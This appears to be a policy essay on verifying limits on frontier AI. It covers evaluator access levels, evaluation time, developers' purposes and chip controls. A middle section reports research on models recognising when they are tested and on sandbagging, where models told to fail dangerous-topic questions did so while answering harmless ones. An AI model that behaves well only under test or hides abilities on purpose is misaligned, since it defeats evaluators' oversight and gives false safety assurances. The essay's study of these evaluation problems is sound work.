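Inspectors could also test the finished model. A rule might, for example, allow researchers to share any model that could not help someone make a biological weapon. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, examine what an outside evaluator would need for such a test. They consider access to the model, information about it and time, and define three levels:

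| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word ("grey-box") | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it ("white-box") | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release that depends on the result |

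The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the standards the code mentions, from current best practice at AL1 to more innovative methods at AL3.

Giving evaluators more access mainly reduces the risk that they miss a dangerous ability. If the public version of a model refuses a question about viruses, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. Evaluators therefore want a version without refusals or filters. That version needs strict isolation, as the Hugging Face attack showed. With AL3 access, evaluators can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether an ability appears.

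Evaluators who know what data the developer used and what its own tests found can concentrate on gaps in those tests. They also need time to repair a faulty test and run it again. In 2025 Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues treat more than 20 working days as the long end of the range for an evaluation.

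Developers have reasons to limit access. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. That seems right for most evaluators, though a foreign inspector under MIRI's treaty would worry a developer more than an invited evaluator would.

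A test can show that a model has an ability, but even with the best access it cannot prove that the model lacks one, because evaluators may not have found the right question to ask or the right tools to give the model. Scher writes that nobody can yet put a reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model can tell that it is one. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and their human comparison group scored 0.92. These models date from early 2025. Scher, citing documents that Anthropic and Meta published in 2026, describes newer ones as increasingly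 aware of tests.

Safety tests are less informative when a model can tell it is being tested. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 independent trials, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. But if it recognises 900 of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. Evaluators do not know how many trials the model recognised, so they cannot correct for this.

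A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to fail questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while still doing well on harmless ones. The experiment doesn't show that models do this without being told to. An inspector's more immediate worry is that a developer could train a model to fail the official test.

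Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by copying real customers' tasks, and they can also look inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising tests, after which some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Evaluators who can only ask the model questions can't run that experiment, so models' growing awareness of tests is a strong argument for AL3.

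### The trouble with purpose

Inspectors would not know why a developer had trained its models even if they knew where every chip was, how much computation each run took, which runs were training and what the resulting models could do.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. This took about 900 comparisons. The work was partly safety research, because it let people guide a system towards a goal they could not easily write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the same technique to train ChatGPT. An inspector visiting in 2017 could have confirmed that the work was research without learning anything about the product it would lead to.

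A laboratory today might use 10²³ FLOP to train a model that follows instructions more reliably. It could publish the result as safety research, sell the model, or do both. The chips, the power readings and the test scores would be the same in each case. The laboratory might not have decided yet, so questioning its staff might not reveal whether the work is only for research.

The International Court of Justice handled a similar problem with Japan's whaling by comparing the planned catch with what the stated research required. One of the 28 ways to verify limits on AI research in Scher's catalogue is to make laboratories register their research plans in advance, which would allow the same kind of comparison. Inspectors could then ask why a study that called for ten small models had produced one large one.

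Statisticians can estimate how many whales a study needs to measure a change in a population, but no comparable method exists for working out how large a model must be to reveal a safety problem. Some problems may appear only in the largest models. A safety researcher could therefore honestly argue for a training run of almost any size, and a company that wanted a product could make the same argument.

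The best evidence of purpose would come from people and documents. For declared laboratories, Scher favours automated review of their code and of what they ask their models to do. He also considers auditors who work inside the laboratory full time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors have done at American power reactors since 1978. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably work best against secret projects. He suggests rewards like the US Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

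People are a promising source of information because so few can advance the most capable AI. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands worldwide. Watching them closely would seriously intrude on their privacy, and he warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. These methods would also work less well if AI systems did most of the research, since a secret project would then have fewer employees who might report it.

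A licence that only forbade the developer to sell a model or offer it to outsiders would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check compliance from contracts and accounts. It would catch a laboratory that openly turned its research model into a product, but not one that used the model internally to build its successor.

### The case for optimism

Optimists reply that inspectors may not need to know a developer's purpose if they can control the chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a handful of factories. A data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Even 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross MIRI's limit by accident. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, whereas plutonium stays usable far longer.

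They can also address the concern about small research clusters. According to Scher, people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. A secret laboratory that found a better training method would therefore probably want a large cluster to test and use it. If all large clusters were inspected, reviewers could search the code for methods they did not recognise. Finding one would be evidence of forbidden research elsewhere.

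This is a good argument about large training runs, and it implies that a cap on computation is much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose. It depends on governments registering existing chips before their owners can disperse or conceal them. It also weakens as efficiency improves, because a dangerous run then needs fewer chips.

The argument is least convincing for models that already exist, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them could hold the terabyte model from the earlier example, and the draft treaty allows 16 outside monitored buildings. Someone who stole a research-only model could therefore run it on a cluster that inspectors had no duty to monitor. Preventing this depends mainly on the security of the laboratories that hold the original.
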